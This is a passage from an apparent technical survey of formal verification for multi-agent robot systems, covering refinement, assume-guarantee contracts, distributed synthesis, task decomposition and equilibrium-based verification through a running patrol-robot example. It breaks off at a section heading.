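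The conditions can reject a design that satisfies Φ. The earlier timetable CPP, PCP, PPC always leaves two robots on patrol, so n never changes. The timetable fails initialisation because n starts at 3. Even if the engineer allowed n to start at 2, the timetable would stutter for ever, which the abstract system cannot do. Adding an abstract action that leaves n unchanged would allow the timetable, but it would also allow robots to pass the token around without charging.

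The proof also guarantees no more than the abstract description contains. If robots 1 and 2 passed the token only to each other, n would still alternate between 3 and 2 and all four conditions would hold, but robot 3 would never charge, which violates L₃. The engineer can prevent this by including the order of turns in the meso-level specification and making the robots' names observable. Every run at that level then satisfies L₁, L₂ and L₃, so a correct refinement to the micro level preserves them and Φ.

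### What the reply establishes

The self-assembling robots show that refinement can establish a property that no robot has alone. But they are not a hard test of the objection, because the target shape is a set of positions and each robot has a position. The macro and micro levels are therefore described in the same terms from the start. The same is true of the patrol team, where n is the number of robots patrolling. A glider is neither a cell nor a fixed set of cells, so an engineer developing one has to invent the link between the levels before proving anything about it.

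Refinement also does not supply the design. The gradient, the seed and the scaffold came from Støy and Nagpal's work. Li and Smith learned from a failed proof where their version was incomplete, but they had to choose the repair. Polack and Stepney consider classical refinement to be repeated guesswork too, in which the guesser's experience is crucial. Automatic decomposition is meant to do some of this work by computing individual tasks from a team task.

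The result also depends on the model's assumptions. MAZE assumes that messages never get lost, because losses would greatly complicate the agents' rules. If a radio fault destroyed the patrol team's token, all three robots would stay on patrol until their batteries ran out, leaving the site unguarded even though the proof would still be valid for the model.

### Event-B and continuous movement

Researchers have since developed other emergent behaviour by refinement. Li and Smith describe a study in Event-B by Laibinis and colleagues, who start with a macro-level specification of foraging ants and add details of individual behaviour and cooperation at each refinement step. Li and Smith consider this approach similar to their own, except that it isn't divided into three levels, and find it unclear how it would handle messages that arrive late.

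These methods describe behaviour as a sequence of separate actions, whereas physical robots move continuously. *A Formal Framework for Reasoning Emergent Behaviors in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2016) lets an engineer specify both the continuous dynamics of the robots and the discrete programs that control them. It has its own notion of refinement for proving that the robots' individual behaviour produces a property of the swarm. Li and colleagues demonstrate the framework on a simple scenario in which a swarm reaches consensus, so it is unclear how well it works for more complicated tasks.

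The patrol team would benefit from such a combination because the token design leaves out battery life. If each charge takes c minutes, a robot has to patrol for at least 2c minutes between charges while the other two take their turns. A battery that lasts less than 2c minutes will run out, even though the discrete design passes all four conditions. With N robots and one token, the wait is at least (N − 1)c minutes. A large team therefore needs several tokens, and the engineer then has to prove that there are always fewer tokens than robots.

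## Building a global guarantee from contracts between agents

The refinement proof for the patrol team's token needed a model of all three robots at once. If the robots come from different makers, it may be that nobody has such a model. Contracts let each maker verify its own robot. A contract pairs an assumption about an agent's surroundings with a guarantee about how the agent will behave if the assumption holds.

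An agent's contract needs an assumption about its surroundings because the agent may fail if they misbehave. In an example by Abadi and Lamport, a component that passes on values fails because a neighbour changes a signal after the component reads it but before the component responds.

### When an agent satisfies a contract

Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, treat the assumption A and the guarantee G as sets of runs. (With G taken, "always" appears as □ below.) An agent that permits the set of runs M satisfies the contract (A, G) if

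M ∩ A ⊆ G

An agent satisfies the contract if the guarantee G holds in every run where the assumption A holds. The other runs, the set ¬A, are unrestricted, so the most permissive agent that satisfies the contract has the runs G ∪ ¬A. Benveniste and colleagues put the contract into canonical form by replacing G with this set. The same agents still satisfy it, and contracts with the same assumption become identical if their guarantees differ only on runs outside that assumption.

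A contract (A, G) in this form refines another contract (A′, G′) if

A ⊇ A′ and G ⊆ G′

so it assumes less and guarantees more. Suppose the old model of robot 2 assumes that a charging point becomes free within 10 minutes of its arrival and guarantees to be back on patrol within an hour. A new model that tolerates a wait of 20 minutes and is back within 45 can replace it without anyone rechecking robots 1 and 3. A model that is back within 30 minutes but tolerates a wait of only 5 cannot, although it is faster.

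### Combining contracts

When two agents work together, each is part of the other's surroundings. The contract for the pair is

G = G₁ ∩ G₂

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

The pair gives both guarantees. Without the second term, the outside world would have to satisfy both assumptions. That term adds to the pair's assumption every run that breaks a guarantee. The assumption does not have to exclude these runs, because they cannot occur if both agents satisfy their contracts. One agent's guarantee can therefore discharge part of the other's assumption. The rover study relied on a simple case, in which each component's guarantee implied the whole of the next component's assumption.

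Benveniste and colleagues prove that if two agents each satisfy their own contract, together they satisfy the combined contract. In canonical form the proof takes one line: M₁ ⊆ G₁ and M₂ ⊆ G₂, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ G₁ ∩ G₂. The engineer should still check the joint assumption, because there may be no environment that meets it. If robot 1 assumes that the shared charging line carries 24 volts and robot 2 assumes 48, no line can meet both assumptions, and the team may be unusable even though neither robot is faulty.

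Two contracts for the same agent combine differently:

A = A₁ ∪ A₂ and G = G₁ ∩ G₂

Benveniste and colleagues use the example of a control unit with a monitor that can shut it down. One contract assumes that the control unit has no fault and guarantees the correct output. The other assumes that the monitor has no fault and guarantees that a certain dangerous output never occurs. The combined contract assumes only that the two do not both fail. Because the guarantees are in canonical form, each still applies only when its own assumption holds.

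One can also work backwards from the whole system's contract and the contracts of the agents already chosen to find the contract that a missing agent must refine. Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia describe an operation for this in *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume Guarantee Contracts*. Roughly, the missing agent may rely on the system's assumption and the existing agents' guarantees, and it must ensure the system's guarantee and the existing agents' assumptions.

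### The patrol team's token as a contract

Let tokenᵢ mean that robot i holds the token. Each robot has the contract

Aᵢ = □(tokenᵢ ⇒ no other robot holds the token)

Gᵢ = □(chargeᵢ ⇒ tokenᵢ)

Suppose all the assumptions hold and robots 1 and 2 charge at the same moment. By their guarantees, both hold the token, which contradicts A₁. So at most one robot charges at any time, at least two patrol, and Φ holds.

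So far nothing discharges the robots' assumptions, because no guarantee covers how the token moves. We can add a radio service that carries the token from robot to robot. It assumes B, that the team starts with exactly one token, and guarantees U, that no two robots ever hold the token at the same time. Every run in which B holds then belongs to the joint assumption. If U also holds, so do all the robots' assumptions, and the first term of the formula includes the run. If U fails, the radio service has broken its guarantee, and the second term includes the run. The environment therefore only has to ensure B.

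The makers can check their robots without knowing how the radio works, and the radio's engineers don't need to know what the token is for. But the contract is weaker than the refinement proof. A robot that never charges satisfies Gᵢ, so the contract doesn't imply the local specifications.

### Promises that depend on each other

Without the radio service, the robots have to pass the token among themselves, and a robot that keeps a copy creates a second token. With only two robots, robot 1's program may malfunction once it receives two tokens, so its maker guarantees that it never copies the token, but only on the assumption that robot 2 never does. Robot 2's maker gives the same guarantee in reverse. These guarantees alone don't establish that neither robot ever copies the token, because each depends on the other robot's behaviour.

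This does not follow from the definition M ∩ A ⊆ G. A run in which both robots copy the token satisfies both contracts, because it violates both assumptions. The composition formula reflects this by excluding only those runs from the joint assumption, and the environment cannot prevent them.

Abadi and Lamport therefore read a contract more strictly, requiring that the guarantee remain true for at least one step longer than the assumption. A robot that copies the token first now violates its contract, whatever the other robot does later. Both guarantees hold in the first state. If neither robot has copied the token up to step n, both assumptions hold up to step n, so both guarantees hold up to step n + 1. By induction, neither robot can be the first to copy the token, and they can't both copy it at the same step.

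The assumption can be much simpler than a full description of the other agent. Abadi and Lamport discuss two processes that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers, a and b. One subtracts b from a whenever a is larger, and the other subtracts a from b whenever b is larger. If an engineer changes the first process so that it copies b before comparing and subtracting, it might subtract an outdated value. The engineer can rule this out by assuming only that b does not change while a is larger than b, which the other process guarantees.

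The step-by-step argument works only for safety properties. Abadi and Lamport give the example of two processes, one of which repeatedly sets c to the value of d while the other repeatedly sets d to the value of c. Both variables start at 0. If each process guarantees that its variable is always 0 provided the other's is, both variables stay at 0. Each process also guarantees that its variable will eventually equal 1 if the other's does, but both variables still stay at 0 forever.

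The patrol robots can get stuck in the same way. Suppose each robot's contract is to pass on the token eventually, provided that the others do. Robot 1 holds the token and never passes it on, so robots 2 and 3 never have it to pass. All three assumptions are false, so no contract is broken. Φ still holds in the model, but robots 2 and 3 never charge. The stricter reading does not help, because there is no step at which the first violation occurs. Abadi and Lamport call such failures "sins of omission".

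A deadline removes the circularity. If each robot guarantees to pass on the token within 10 steps of receiving it, and delivery takes one step, the token returns to each robot at least every 33 steps. Each guarantee now depends only on an earlier event, and a violation would occur at a definite moment. If the robots also guarantee to charge whenever they hold the token, the local specifications follow.

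Some requirements are liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually but set no deadline. Yih-Kuen Tsay developed composition rules that allow these properties in assumptions. Namjoshi and Trefler show in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning* that several established rules cannot prove certain true statements about two components, typically liveness properties. A proof may therefore fail because the rule, though safe to use, is too weak, even when the statement is true.

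### A negotiation among electricity users

Brazier, Jonker, Treur and colleagues applied this kind of reasoning to a larger example in *Compositional Verification of a Multi-Agent System for One-to-Many Negotiation* (2004). An electricity company wants to avoid a peak in demand. Its agent offers customers' agents a table of rewards for cutting consumption by various percentages, and each customer's agent replies with the cut it would accept. If the predicted demand is still too high, the company's agent offers a new table. The company's agent may not lower any reward, and the customers' agents may not withdraw cuts they have already offered. The negotiation ends when the predicted demand is acceptable or the rewards have practically reached their maximum.

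The verification has two layers. The upper layer derives the properties of the negotiation from those of the agents, and the lower layer derives each agent's properties from those of its components. The proof that the negotiation terminates, for example, belongs to the upper layer. If the company's agent guarantees to raise a reward by at least 1 unit in every new round, and the reward starts at 10 and may not exceed 30, there can be at most 20 increases, whatever the customers do. But the negotiation may end with demand still too high. Proving that it succeeds also requires a guarantee that the customers will accept large enough cuts at the maximum reward. No protocol can provide that guarantee, because it depends on what the customers want.

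Finding the right properties for each agent can be harder than proving that they suffice. Herlea, Jonker and colleagues (1999), in *Specification of Behavioural Requirements within Compositional Multi-Agent System Design*, recommend writing them down during the design so that anyone who verifies the system later doesn't have to reverse-engineer them. In their case study, agents notify users of new information on the web. The initial requirement was that the user be kept "aware" of relevant new information. The formal version had to distinguish information already available when the user registers an interest from information that appears later, and it had to cover users who withdraw their interest.

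### Requirements that agents can meet by degrees

The contracts so far are either satisfied or violated. *Contract-based Design and Verification of Multi-Agent Systems with Quantitative Temporal Requirements* (Dewes and Dimitrova, 2024) uses a version of LTL that gives each run a value between 0 and 1. "And" takes the lower of two values, "or" takes the higher, and an engineer can also form weighted averages. The agents must achieve the best value that their environment allows.

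Their main example has two trucks and a camera vehicle serving a construction site. After each call, the camera vehicle and at least one truck must reach the site within two steps. This shared requirement counts for half of the total value, and each vehicle's own requirement counts for a sixth. Each truck is supposed to keep returning to its base for two consecutive steps and never travel in bad weather. It scores 1 if it does both, ½ if it keeps returning but travels in bad weather, and 0 if it doesn't keep returning. If calls and bad weather never stop, the best possible total is 5/6. The trucks can achieve this by sharing the trips and scoring ½ each, or by having one truck make all the trips and score 0 while the other scores 1.

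The trucks have to agree on one of these arrangements. For each total value, the contract lists the permitted combinations of individual scores, together with assumptions and guarantees that coordinate the agents, for example by making the trucks take turns. If the other agents' behaviour makes every permitted combination impossible, an agent only has to satisfy its own requirement as well as it can.

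Dewes and Dimitrova prove that agents satisfying such a contract achieve the best possible total. Conversely, every system that achieves it satisfies some contract of this kind. The converse is of limited use to an engineer, because the contract in the proof prescribes each agent's exact program. The engineer still has to find a contract that leaves the agents' makers some freedom.

The shared requirement must be a safety property, and each local requirement may refer only to the agent's own actions and to inputs from the environment. The patrol team's Φ and Lᵢ meet these conditions. However, in the model every agent can observe all the others' actions, which the patrol robots may not be able to do.

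The method was tested on six small systems, on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Dewes and Dimitrova compared it with a direct check of the whole system, stopping after 30 minutes:

| System | Agents | Contract check | Recheck after changing one agent | Whole-system check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery vehicles | 3 | 329 s | 24 s | not finished |
| Collaborative tasks | 4 | 50 s | 4 s | 34 s |
| Collaborative tasks, scaled up | 6 | 156 s | 13 s | 289 s |
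| Helping robots | 3 | 1.5 s | 0.2 s | 1.3 s |
| Helping robots | 5 | 15.7 s | 3.1 s | 9.1 s |
| Synchronised response | 3 | 439 s | 10 s | not finished |

The contract check was slower on three of the systems, faster on one, and the only method to finish on the other two. It handles more automata (the state machines that represent programs and formulas), but they are smaller, so it needs less memory. The times include checking that the contract is valid but exclude writing it. A failed check does not prove that the system is faulty, because the contract may be unsuitable.

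Contracts most clearly reduce rechecking when an engineer changes one agent's program, because only that agent has to be rechecked. Changing a requirement is riskier, even if the change relaxes it. Suppose truck 1 no longer loses value by travelling in bad weather. It should then make all the bad-weather trips, so a contract that sends truck 2 on any of them prevents the team from achieving the best total.

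### Fixing the coordination in advance

In all these examples, the contracts depend on a mechanism that coordinates the agents, such as a token or a negotiation protocol. In *A Reference Architecture for Autonomous Networks*, a paper on telephone and data networks run by software agents, Sifakis, Li and colleagues (2025) propose choosing this mechanism, the architecture, first. They argue that an architecture can guarantee certain global properties by construction, and that a community can test and reuse it as a standard solution. For the patrol team, the architecture would be the token and the rules for passing it on. A proof that at most one robot charges at a time would then apply to any three robots that obey the rules.

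Sifakis (2026) explains in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* why to start there. Agents that are harmless individually can form a system that behaves dangerously, and this behaviour is hard to analyse and verify after the fact. For example, large systems may suffer from deadlocks or livelocks, in which agents stay busy without making progress. The token robots that all wait for another to act first are a small example of deadlock.

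Sifakis does not claim to have found the right architecture. He considers a single central agent impractical for large systems because it limits their size, slows them down and can fail. But without a centre, coordination is more difficult and emergent behaviour is harder to predict, so he expects the best solution to lie in between, with some hierarchy. The architecture must also cope with agents that join, leave, move or change groups. The token architecture cannot do this if the robot holding the token breaks down.

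So far, the proposal is a research programme, not a proven method. Sifakis notes that AI agents exchange messages in ordinary language and that rigorous results on coordinating them are sorely lacking. This also affects any attempt to write contracts for language-model agents. In a 2025 paper, Sifakis, Li and colleagues regard simulation and testing as the only feasible way to assess the overall trustworthiness of an autonomous system.

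### Effects that no assumption mentions

A contract protects an agent only against the conditions written into it. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, report that projects with several suppliers often fail because the description of a component's surroundings is incomplete. It may omit how other parts can fail, how they can interfere through shared resources, or the limits within which the component must work. They argue that contracts help because engineers must state their assumptions early, when a conflict is still easy to resolve.

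Suppose robot 1's charging point stands in a narrow corridor. While robot 1 is charging, robot 2 cannot get past and waits behind it with its patrol program running. Robot 3 is patrolling a distant building. Every robot satisfies its token contract, the radio service satisfies its own, and the state is CPP, so Φ holds even though most of the site is unwatched.

The composition formula cannot reveal the blocked corridor, because the contracts contain no variable for position. In the model, a run in which robot 2 moves freely and a run in which it is stuck are the same sequence of states, so no calculation with sets of runs can tell them apart. Engineers can generate monitors from contracts to help diagnose failures in a running system, but a monitor for these contracts would not raise an alarm. Someone has to notice the blocked corridor, in a simulation with a realistic map or at the site,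 and add positions to the model. Robot 2's contract can then state the assumption that the corridor is clear, and the engineer can see that no other agent guarantees it.

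## Splitting a team task into individual tasks

Engineers can use contracts to check an existing division of labour, while distributed synthesis computes one. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize*, Pnueli and Rosner (1990) define the problem in terms of a global specification and an architecture, which records what each agent can observe. A solution gives each agent a finite-memory program that chooses its next action from what the agent has observed so far. Together, the programs must satisfy the specification whatever the environment does.

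The patrol team has easy solutions. Each robot can follow its own line of the timetable CPP, PCP, PPC without observing anything. The problem becomes hard when the robots must react to events that only some of them notice.

### Why separate observations make the problem undecidable

Pnueli and Rosner proved that the problem is undecidable even for two agents, if each receives signals from the environment that the other cannot observe. Their proof relies on the halting problem, the result that no algorithm can determine for every computer program whether it eventually stops.

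In outline, suppose that robots 1 and 2 each have a private button. Whenever someone presses it, the robot must print a snapshot of the memory of some fixed computer program. The specification has four rules:

- A robot's first snapshot shows the program's starting state.
- If both robots print at the same time after equally many requests, their snapshots are identical.
- If they print at the same time and one robot is a single request ahead, its snapshot shows the program one step later than the other's.
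- A robot that keeps receiving requests eventually prints a snapshot in which the program has stopped.

Robot 1 cannot detect whether robot 2 is level with it or one request ahead, so its snapshot has to be right in both cases. For example, its tenth snapshot must match robot 2's tenth, and robot 2's eleventh must follow from it by one step of the program. The robots can only do this by printing the program's true history. Finite memory is enough if the program stops, but the robots cannot satisfy the last rule if it never stops. An algorithm that could always determine whether suitable robots exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

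If both robots could see both buttons, they could cheat whenever they were level by both printing a "stopped" snapshot from the second request on, and no rule would reveal this. The task is difficult because each robot must act correctly for every situation the other might be in.

### Architectures that remain decidable

*Uniform Distributed Synthesis* (Finkbeiner and Schewe, 2005) shows that the synthesis problem is decidable if and only if the architecture has no information fork. An information fork exists if two agents each receive information from the environment, directly or through others, that the other cannot fully deduce.

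If only robot 1 hears the alarm at the north gate and only robot 2 hears the one at the south gate, there is an information fork. Relaying the north alarm to robot 2 removes the fork, because robot 2 then knows everything that robot 1 knows. Robot 1 doesn't need to receive the south alarm. Pipelines, in which information flows from one agent to the next, and one-way rings are decidable for the same reason. In a two-way ring, the problem is decidable with four agents, but with five, information from the environment can reach two of them from opposite sides, which creates a fork.

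Without a fork, one can rank the agents by how much they know. Finkbeiner and Schewe's algorithm first merges equally informed agents. It then deletes messages from less informed agents to better informed ones, who can predict them anyway. Finally, it solves the remaining problem by eliminating one agent at a time, starting with the best informed.

A decidable problem can still be impractical to solve. *Synthesizing Distributed Systems* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2001) describes this problem as "nonelementary" even for agents in a line with information flowing one way. This means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height, such as 2 to the power of 2 to the power of n, limits the computation.

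Other models allow more architectures. In *Hierarchical Information and the Synthesis of Distributed Strategies* (2015), the ranking may change during a run, and agents may hold incomparable information for a limited number of rounds. *Distributed synthesis for acyclic architectures* (2014) uses a model in which agents exchange information whenever they take part in a joint action. In this model, the problem is decidable for tree-shaped architectures, such as a server with several clients, even if every agent receives its own signals from the environment. Each specification must concern a single agent, though. The patrol team could meet this condition with a dispatcher that takes part in every departure and return, because Φ would then be a condition on the dispatcher's own records.

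An algorithm can also find a small solution, if one exists, even though the problem is undecidable. *Distributed Synthesis for Parameterized Temporal Logics* (2017) recommends bounded synthesis, which fixes the size of the programs, searches for any that work, and can try a larger size if the search fails. For the patrol team, programs with one state fail because each robot would patrol or charge for ever. Two states are enough, as the staggered run CPP, PCC shows. If no solution of any size exists, the search may never end.

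### Robots that are exactly alike

A manufacturer would prefer to install the same program in every robot. Suppose the three robots are identical and deterministic, start in the same state, move in step, make the same observations and cannot communicate. Whenever they are in the same state, they choose the same action and move to the same next state. By induction, they always act alike, so the only possible team states are PPP and CCC. When one robot charges, all three do, and the site is empty. No shared program can therefore satisfy both Φ and the local specifications.

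Ehlers and Finkbeiner (2017), in *Symmetric Synthesis*, studied identical agents that all see the same inputs but in a rotated order. Any difference between the agents' actions must come from an earlier difference in their inputs. For example, each of three patrol robots might see its own battery level first, then the next robot's, then the remaining one's. With levels of 9, 7 and 8, the robots can let the one with the lowest battery go first. With 9, 9 and 9, they all see the same thing and must act alike. Among four robots with levels of 7, 9, 7 and 9, robots 1 and 3 see the same sequence and must act alike, as must robots 2 and 4.

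When every agent sees all inputs, an algorithm can decide in time exponential in the number of agents whether a symmetric solution exists. When agents see only some of the inputs, the problem is undecidable, even for some architectures where it would be decidable if the agents could run different programs.

Messages alone do not break the symmetry, because identical robots send identical messages. Ehlers and Finkbeiner recall that processes on a ring cannot elect a leader symmetrically. The token protocol works because one robot holds the token at the start. Randomness can supply the missing difference, but what it guarantees depends on how the robots use it:

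| Remedy | Requirements | Φ | Local specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different places in a timetable | Common clock | On every run | On every run |
| Token | One initial holder, reliable messages | On every run | On every run, if holders must charge and pass it on by a deadline |
| Random charging slot, no messages | Common clock | With high probability | On every run |
| Random draw, then a timetable | Common clock, reliable messages | On every run | With probability 1 |

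For the random slot, each robot picks one of m steps at the start and charges at that step of every cycle. All three pick the same step with probability 1/m², which is 1 in 100 for a cycle of 10 steps and 1 in 10,000 for a cycle of 100. If they do, the site is empty at that step of every cycle. No other use of randomness removes this risk while the robots act independently, because if each charges at a given step with probability p, all three do so with probability p³, which is zero only if p is zero.

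If the robots can send messages, they can stay on patrol while each draws a number from 1 to 100 and announces it. If the numbers all differ, the robots use them to set the order in the timetable. Otherwise, they draw again. A draw succeeds about 97 per cent of the time. An endless series of failed draws is possible but has probability 0, and even then the robots would keep guarding the site.

### Projecting a task automaton

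Engineers often know a good sequence of events for the whole team but not what each agent has to do to bring it about. They can write the sequence as an automaton, a state machine whose transitions are events, and derive the individual tasks by projection:

1. List the events that each agent performs or can observe.
2. For each agent, remove all other events from the automaton and merge the states that they connected.
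3. Recombine the resulting parts, allowing an event only when every agent that has it on its list is ready for it.
4. Compare the recombined automaton with the original.

Suppose the patrol robots should take turns leaving, so that the events leave₁, back₁, leave₂, back₂, leave₃ and back₃ repeat in this order. If each robot observes only its own events, robot 1's part is the cycle leave₁, back₁, and the other robots have the same cycle with their own events. The recombined parts allow the sequence leave₁, leave₂, leave₃, after which nobody is on patrol. They don't match the team task because the projection onto each robot's events has lost the order of turns.

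The engineer can repair this by letting each robot also observe when its predecessor returns:

- **Robot 1:** leave₁, back₁, back₃
- **Robot 2:** back₁, leave₂, back₂
- **Robot 3:** back₂, leave₃, back₃

At the start, robot 2 is waiting for back₁ and robot 3 for back₂, so only leave₁ can occur. Then only back₁ can occur, which lets robot 2 leave. Following the remaining steps gives exactly the original cycle, and no robot has to observe more than one of another robot's events.

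The recombined automaton always allows every run of the original, so the engineer only has to look for extra runs. If the automata are nondeterministic, the same event may lead to different states, so a stricter comparison is appropriate. This is bisimilarity, which requires the two systems to have matching steps from every pair of corresponding states. Even a successful comparison assumes that the observations are reliable, because missing back₁ would stop the rotation, as would losing the token.

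Projection also helps agents that learn by trial and error. A reward machine is an automaton that tracks progress on a task and determines the learner's reward at each stage. Neary and colleagues split a team's reward machine into one for each agent, so that each agent can learn its own part. *SpecMAGIC* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2026) classifies this decomposition as hand-designed.

If the individual tasks together match the team task and every agent completes its own, the team completes its task. Agents that learn their tasks may sometimes fail, but their individual success rates still set upper and lower limits on the team's. If each of three robots has a 95 per cent chance of completing its part, the chance that all three succeed is between 85 and 95 per cent, however their failures are related. For ten robots, the lower limit falls to 50 per cent. These limits hold only if the individual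 rates were measured with the other robots present, since teammates can get in each other's way.

### Robots with different abilities

So far, the engineer has decided which robot does what. *High-Level, Collaborative Task Planning Grammar and Execution for Heterogeneous Agents* (Fang and Kress-Gazit, 2024) leaves this decision to an algorithm. Each action in an LTL formula has a number, called a binding. The same robot or robots must do all the actions that share a binding, but the formula does not specify which robots.

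In their farming example, a robot with binding 1 picks up a soil sample in region A. At the same moment, robots with bindings 2 and 3 measure moisture and ultraviolet light in region B. Before the pickup, the robot with binding 2 must also photograph region A, with either a thermal or an ordinary camera. One robot can have several bindings if it has the necessary equipment. The method has four steps:

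1. A program translates the formula into an automaton.
2. Each robot works out which combinations of bindings it could fulfil.
3. A search looks for a path through the automaton on which the available robots cover all bindings, and discards robots that cannot follow the path.
4. Each robot plans its own actions along this path. Before a joint action, it waits until all the others involved have signalled that they are ready.

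The search keeps every robot that can contribute, and the user can then choose a smaller team. In the example, two of the four robots are enough, one with an arm and one with cameras and sensors. In a test with 20 robots, the cheapest team also had two members. Requiring two robots for every binding, in case one breaks down, increased the team to four.

The computation for choosing a team grows in proportion to |E| · 2ᵐ · n, where |E| is the number of transitions in the automaton, m the number of bindings and n the number of robots. It therefore grows only linearly with the number of robots, but each additional binding can double it. Fang and Kress-Gazit tested 3 to 20 robots on the farming task, with 30 random sets of abilities for each team size. They also tested 3 to 10 bindings with four robots. They report the run times in graphs rather than as numbers.

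They also state that the search finds a solution whenever one exists, but the published pseudocode does not support this. It marks each transition as visited when the search first tries it, although the robots still available depend on the path taken so far. If the first path to a transition leaves only unsuitable robots, the search will not try that transition again on another path that leaves suitable ones. Any team the search does find has still passed all the checks.

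The grammar can express Φ. If all three patrol robots have binding 1, □¬((¬patrol)¹) means that at every moment at least one of them is patrolling. But the grammar has no time limits, and the robots cannot yet change their plans in response to events in the environment. The waiting rule is also a weakness on a real site, because if a robot breaks down before a joint action, its partners wait indefinitely.

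### Stating the team's behaviour and leaving out the names

Fawcett and Konidaris (2026), in *Teaming Linear Temporal Logic*, go further in separating what the team does from who does it. In their language, TeamingLTL, an action without a name means that some agent performs it. The operator E applies a formula to every agent, and A requires a single agent to satisfy the whole formula. Square brackets create a separate team for a task, and a number in front of a task requires that many teams without shared members. The complete patrol specification is

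□ patrol ∧ E(□◇ patrol ∧ □◇ charge)

where □ and ◇ again stand for "always" and "eventually". The formula □ 2 patrol would require two different robots on patrol at every moment. A program translates such formulas into ordinary LTL by listing the possible assignments. For n agents and operators nested d deep, the number of terms grows in proportion to nᵈ.

One of Fawcett and Konidaris's tests closely resembles the patrol problem. Six cashiers each work a four-hour shift with a half-hour break, and at least four checkout lanes must be open at all times. Two cashiers want their break at the start, one after an hour and three after two hours. The checker, which only evaluated schedules in this test, rejected this one because three simultaneous breaks would leave only three lanes open. It accepted the schedule after one of the three breaks was moved to the last half hour.

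In another test, a program computed a controller for robots that collect cans and boxes for recycling. One specification assigned two robots to cans and two others to boxes, without fixing which robots did which. For a demonstration with physical robots, Fawcett and Konidaris used the same formula for one robot and for several. They could generate controllers for up to eight robots before the computation took too long, because the controllers grew exponentially.

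The controller is a single program that receives every robot's sensor readings and chooses every robot's actions. Using one program avoids information forks, but the robots depend on a constant connection to it. TeamingLTL therefore makes the specification easier to write but does not solve the distributed problem that Pnueli and Rosner posed.

### A proven plan and learned skills

SpecMAGIC, the system of Guo and colleagues, combines a central planner with robots that have learned to drive. Its specifications contain an LTL formula for each agent, along with rules about order and numbers. An order rule might require one robot to inspect an area before another enters. The number rule Sync[I, α, m] means that at some moment at least m agents from the group I satisfy α. For the patrol team, ¬Sync[{1, 2, 3}, charge, 3] is exactly Φ.

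The planner breaks each formula into sequences of simple subtasks, each of which consists of reaching one thing while avoiding another. It then builds a joint plan by repeatedly choosing a partial plan at random and trying to add a next subtask for some of the agents. It rejects an addition if what one agent has to reach is something that another part of the specification currently forbids. This spares it from constructing the automaton for the whole specification:

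| Agents | States in the full automaton | Partial plans explored | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99 | 8 | 0.02 s |
| 5 | 1,789 | 10 | 0.17 s |
| 10 | more than 118,000 | 13 | 8.64 s |

The figures are averages over ten attempts. A conventional planner that searches the full automaton found no plan within 10 minutes for teams of four or more. Guo and colleagues prove that any plan their method returns satisfies the global specification. They also prove that if a plan exists, the probability of finding it approaches 1 as the number of attempts increases.

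The robots learn only the subtasks. During training, each robot receives random subtasks and is rewarded for its own success and penalized for collisions and for entering forbidden areas. There is no team reward, because one specification may require two subtasks to be done at the same time while another lets them be done independently. The planner takes care of this timing later, so the robots can take on new specifications without further training.

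Guo and colleagues tested SpecMAGIC in simulations with three robots and coloured regions. On tasks with individual, order and number requirements, the team satisfied the whole specification in 91 per cent of runs. On longer tasks of the same kind, this fell to 83 per cent, while 8 per cent of runs violated the specification and the rest did neither within the limit of 2,000 steps. An earlier learning method, ACC-MARL, could handle only individual requirements. When tasks had only these requirements, it succeeded in 21 per cent of runs on the shorter ones and 4 per cent on the longer ones, compared with 95 and 96 per cent for SpecMAGIC. SpecMAGIC's success rate dropped noticeably when robots trained in small teams had to work in larger ones.

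These failures do not contradict the proof, which shows that the specification holds if every robot carries out its subtasks as planned. The success rate also depends on the learned driving, which no theorem covers, and it falls when a robot collides with another, enters a forbidden region or takes too long.

More runs would not turn the success rate into a guarantee. Each reported rate is based on 500 runs, 100 for each of five random seeds. Even if all 500 had succeeded, the failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.6 per cent. If the team repeats the task every day, the risk of at least one failure also grows each day, as it did with each step for the robots that patrolled at random.

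However, the proof for the timetable or the token does not show that a robot can find its charger among obstacles. An engineer could use learned driving for the routes and make the chargers work only for a robot that has the token. A driving error could then delay a charge, but it could not put all three robots on their chargers at once. The engineer would still have to measure how often a robot gets stuck when it should be patrolling.

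## Agents that pursue goals of their own

The planners and contracts described so far assume that each agent follows its specification. If the patrol robots belong to different owners, a local specification is better understood as a goal. A robot may then do anything that serves its goal, and its owner will replace its program if another program serves the goal better.

Goals help to predict behaviour that the rules of a system leave open. In *Rational Verification*, Abate, Gutierrez and colleagues give the example of eBay auctions, where bidders often wait until the last possible moment to bid. The rules allow both early and late bids, so checking all possible runs would not reveal this habit. The habit follows from the deadline and the bidders' wish to win cheaply.

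### Properties that hold in equilibrium

A strategy is a rule that determines an agent's next action from the history so far. If all strategies σ₁, …, σₙ are deterministic, together they produce a single run ρ(σ₁, …, σₙ). They form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can get a run it prefers by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols, for every agent i and every alternative strategy σᵢ′,

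ρ(σ₁, …, σᵢ, …, σₙ) ≽ᵢ ρ(σ₁, …, σᵢ′, …, σₙ)

where ≽ᵢ means that agent i likes the first run at least as much as the second. If an agent's goal is a temporal formula, it prefers every run that satisfies the formula to every run that does not, and is otherwise indifferent.

Rational verification examines only the runs that arise from equilibria. Abate and colleagues distinguish four questions. The last column answers them for the three patrol robots, with Lᵢ as the goal of robot i and Φ as the global property:

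| Problem | Question | Patrol team |
|---|---|---|
| E-Nash | Does the property hold in at least one equilibrium? | Yes, in the staggered run |
| A-Nash | Does it hold in every equilibrium? | No, it fails in the synchronised run |
| Non-Emptiness | Does any equilibrium exist? | Yes |
| Is-NE | Do these particular strategies form an equilibrium? | Yes, if each robot alternates strictly |

Each patrol robot can achieve Lᵢ whatever the others do. All three goals therefore hold in every equilibrium, and any strategies that achieve all three form an equilibrium. A-Nash is then the same as the earlier question of whether L₁, L₂ and L₃ together imply Φ. Equilibrium analysis adds something only when one agent's success depends on what the others do.

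### A game between two robots

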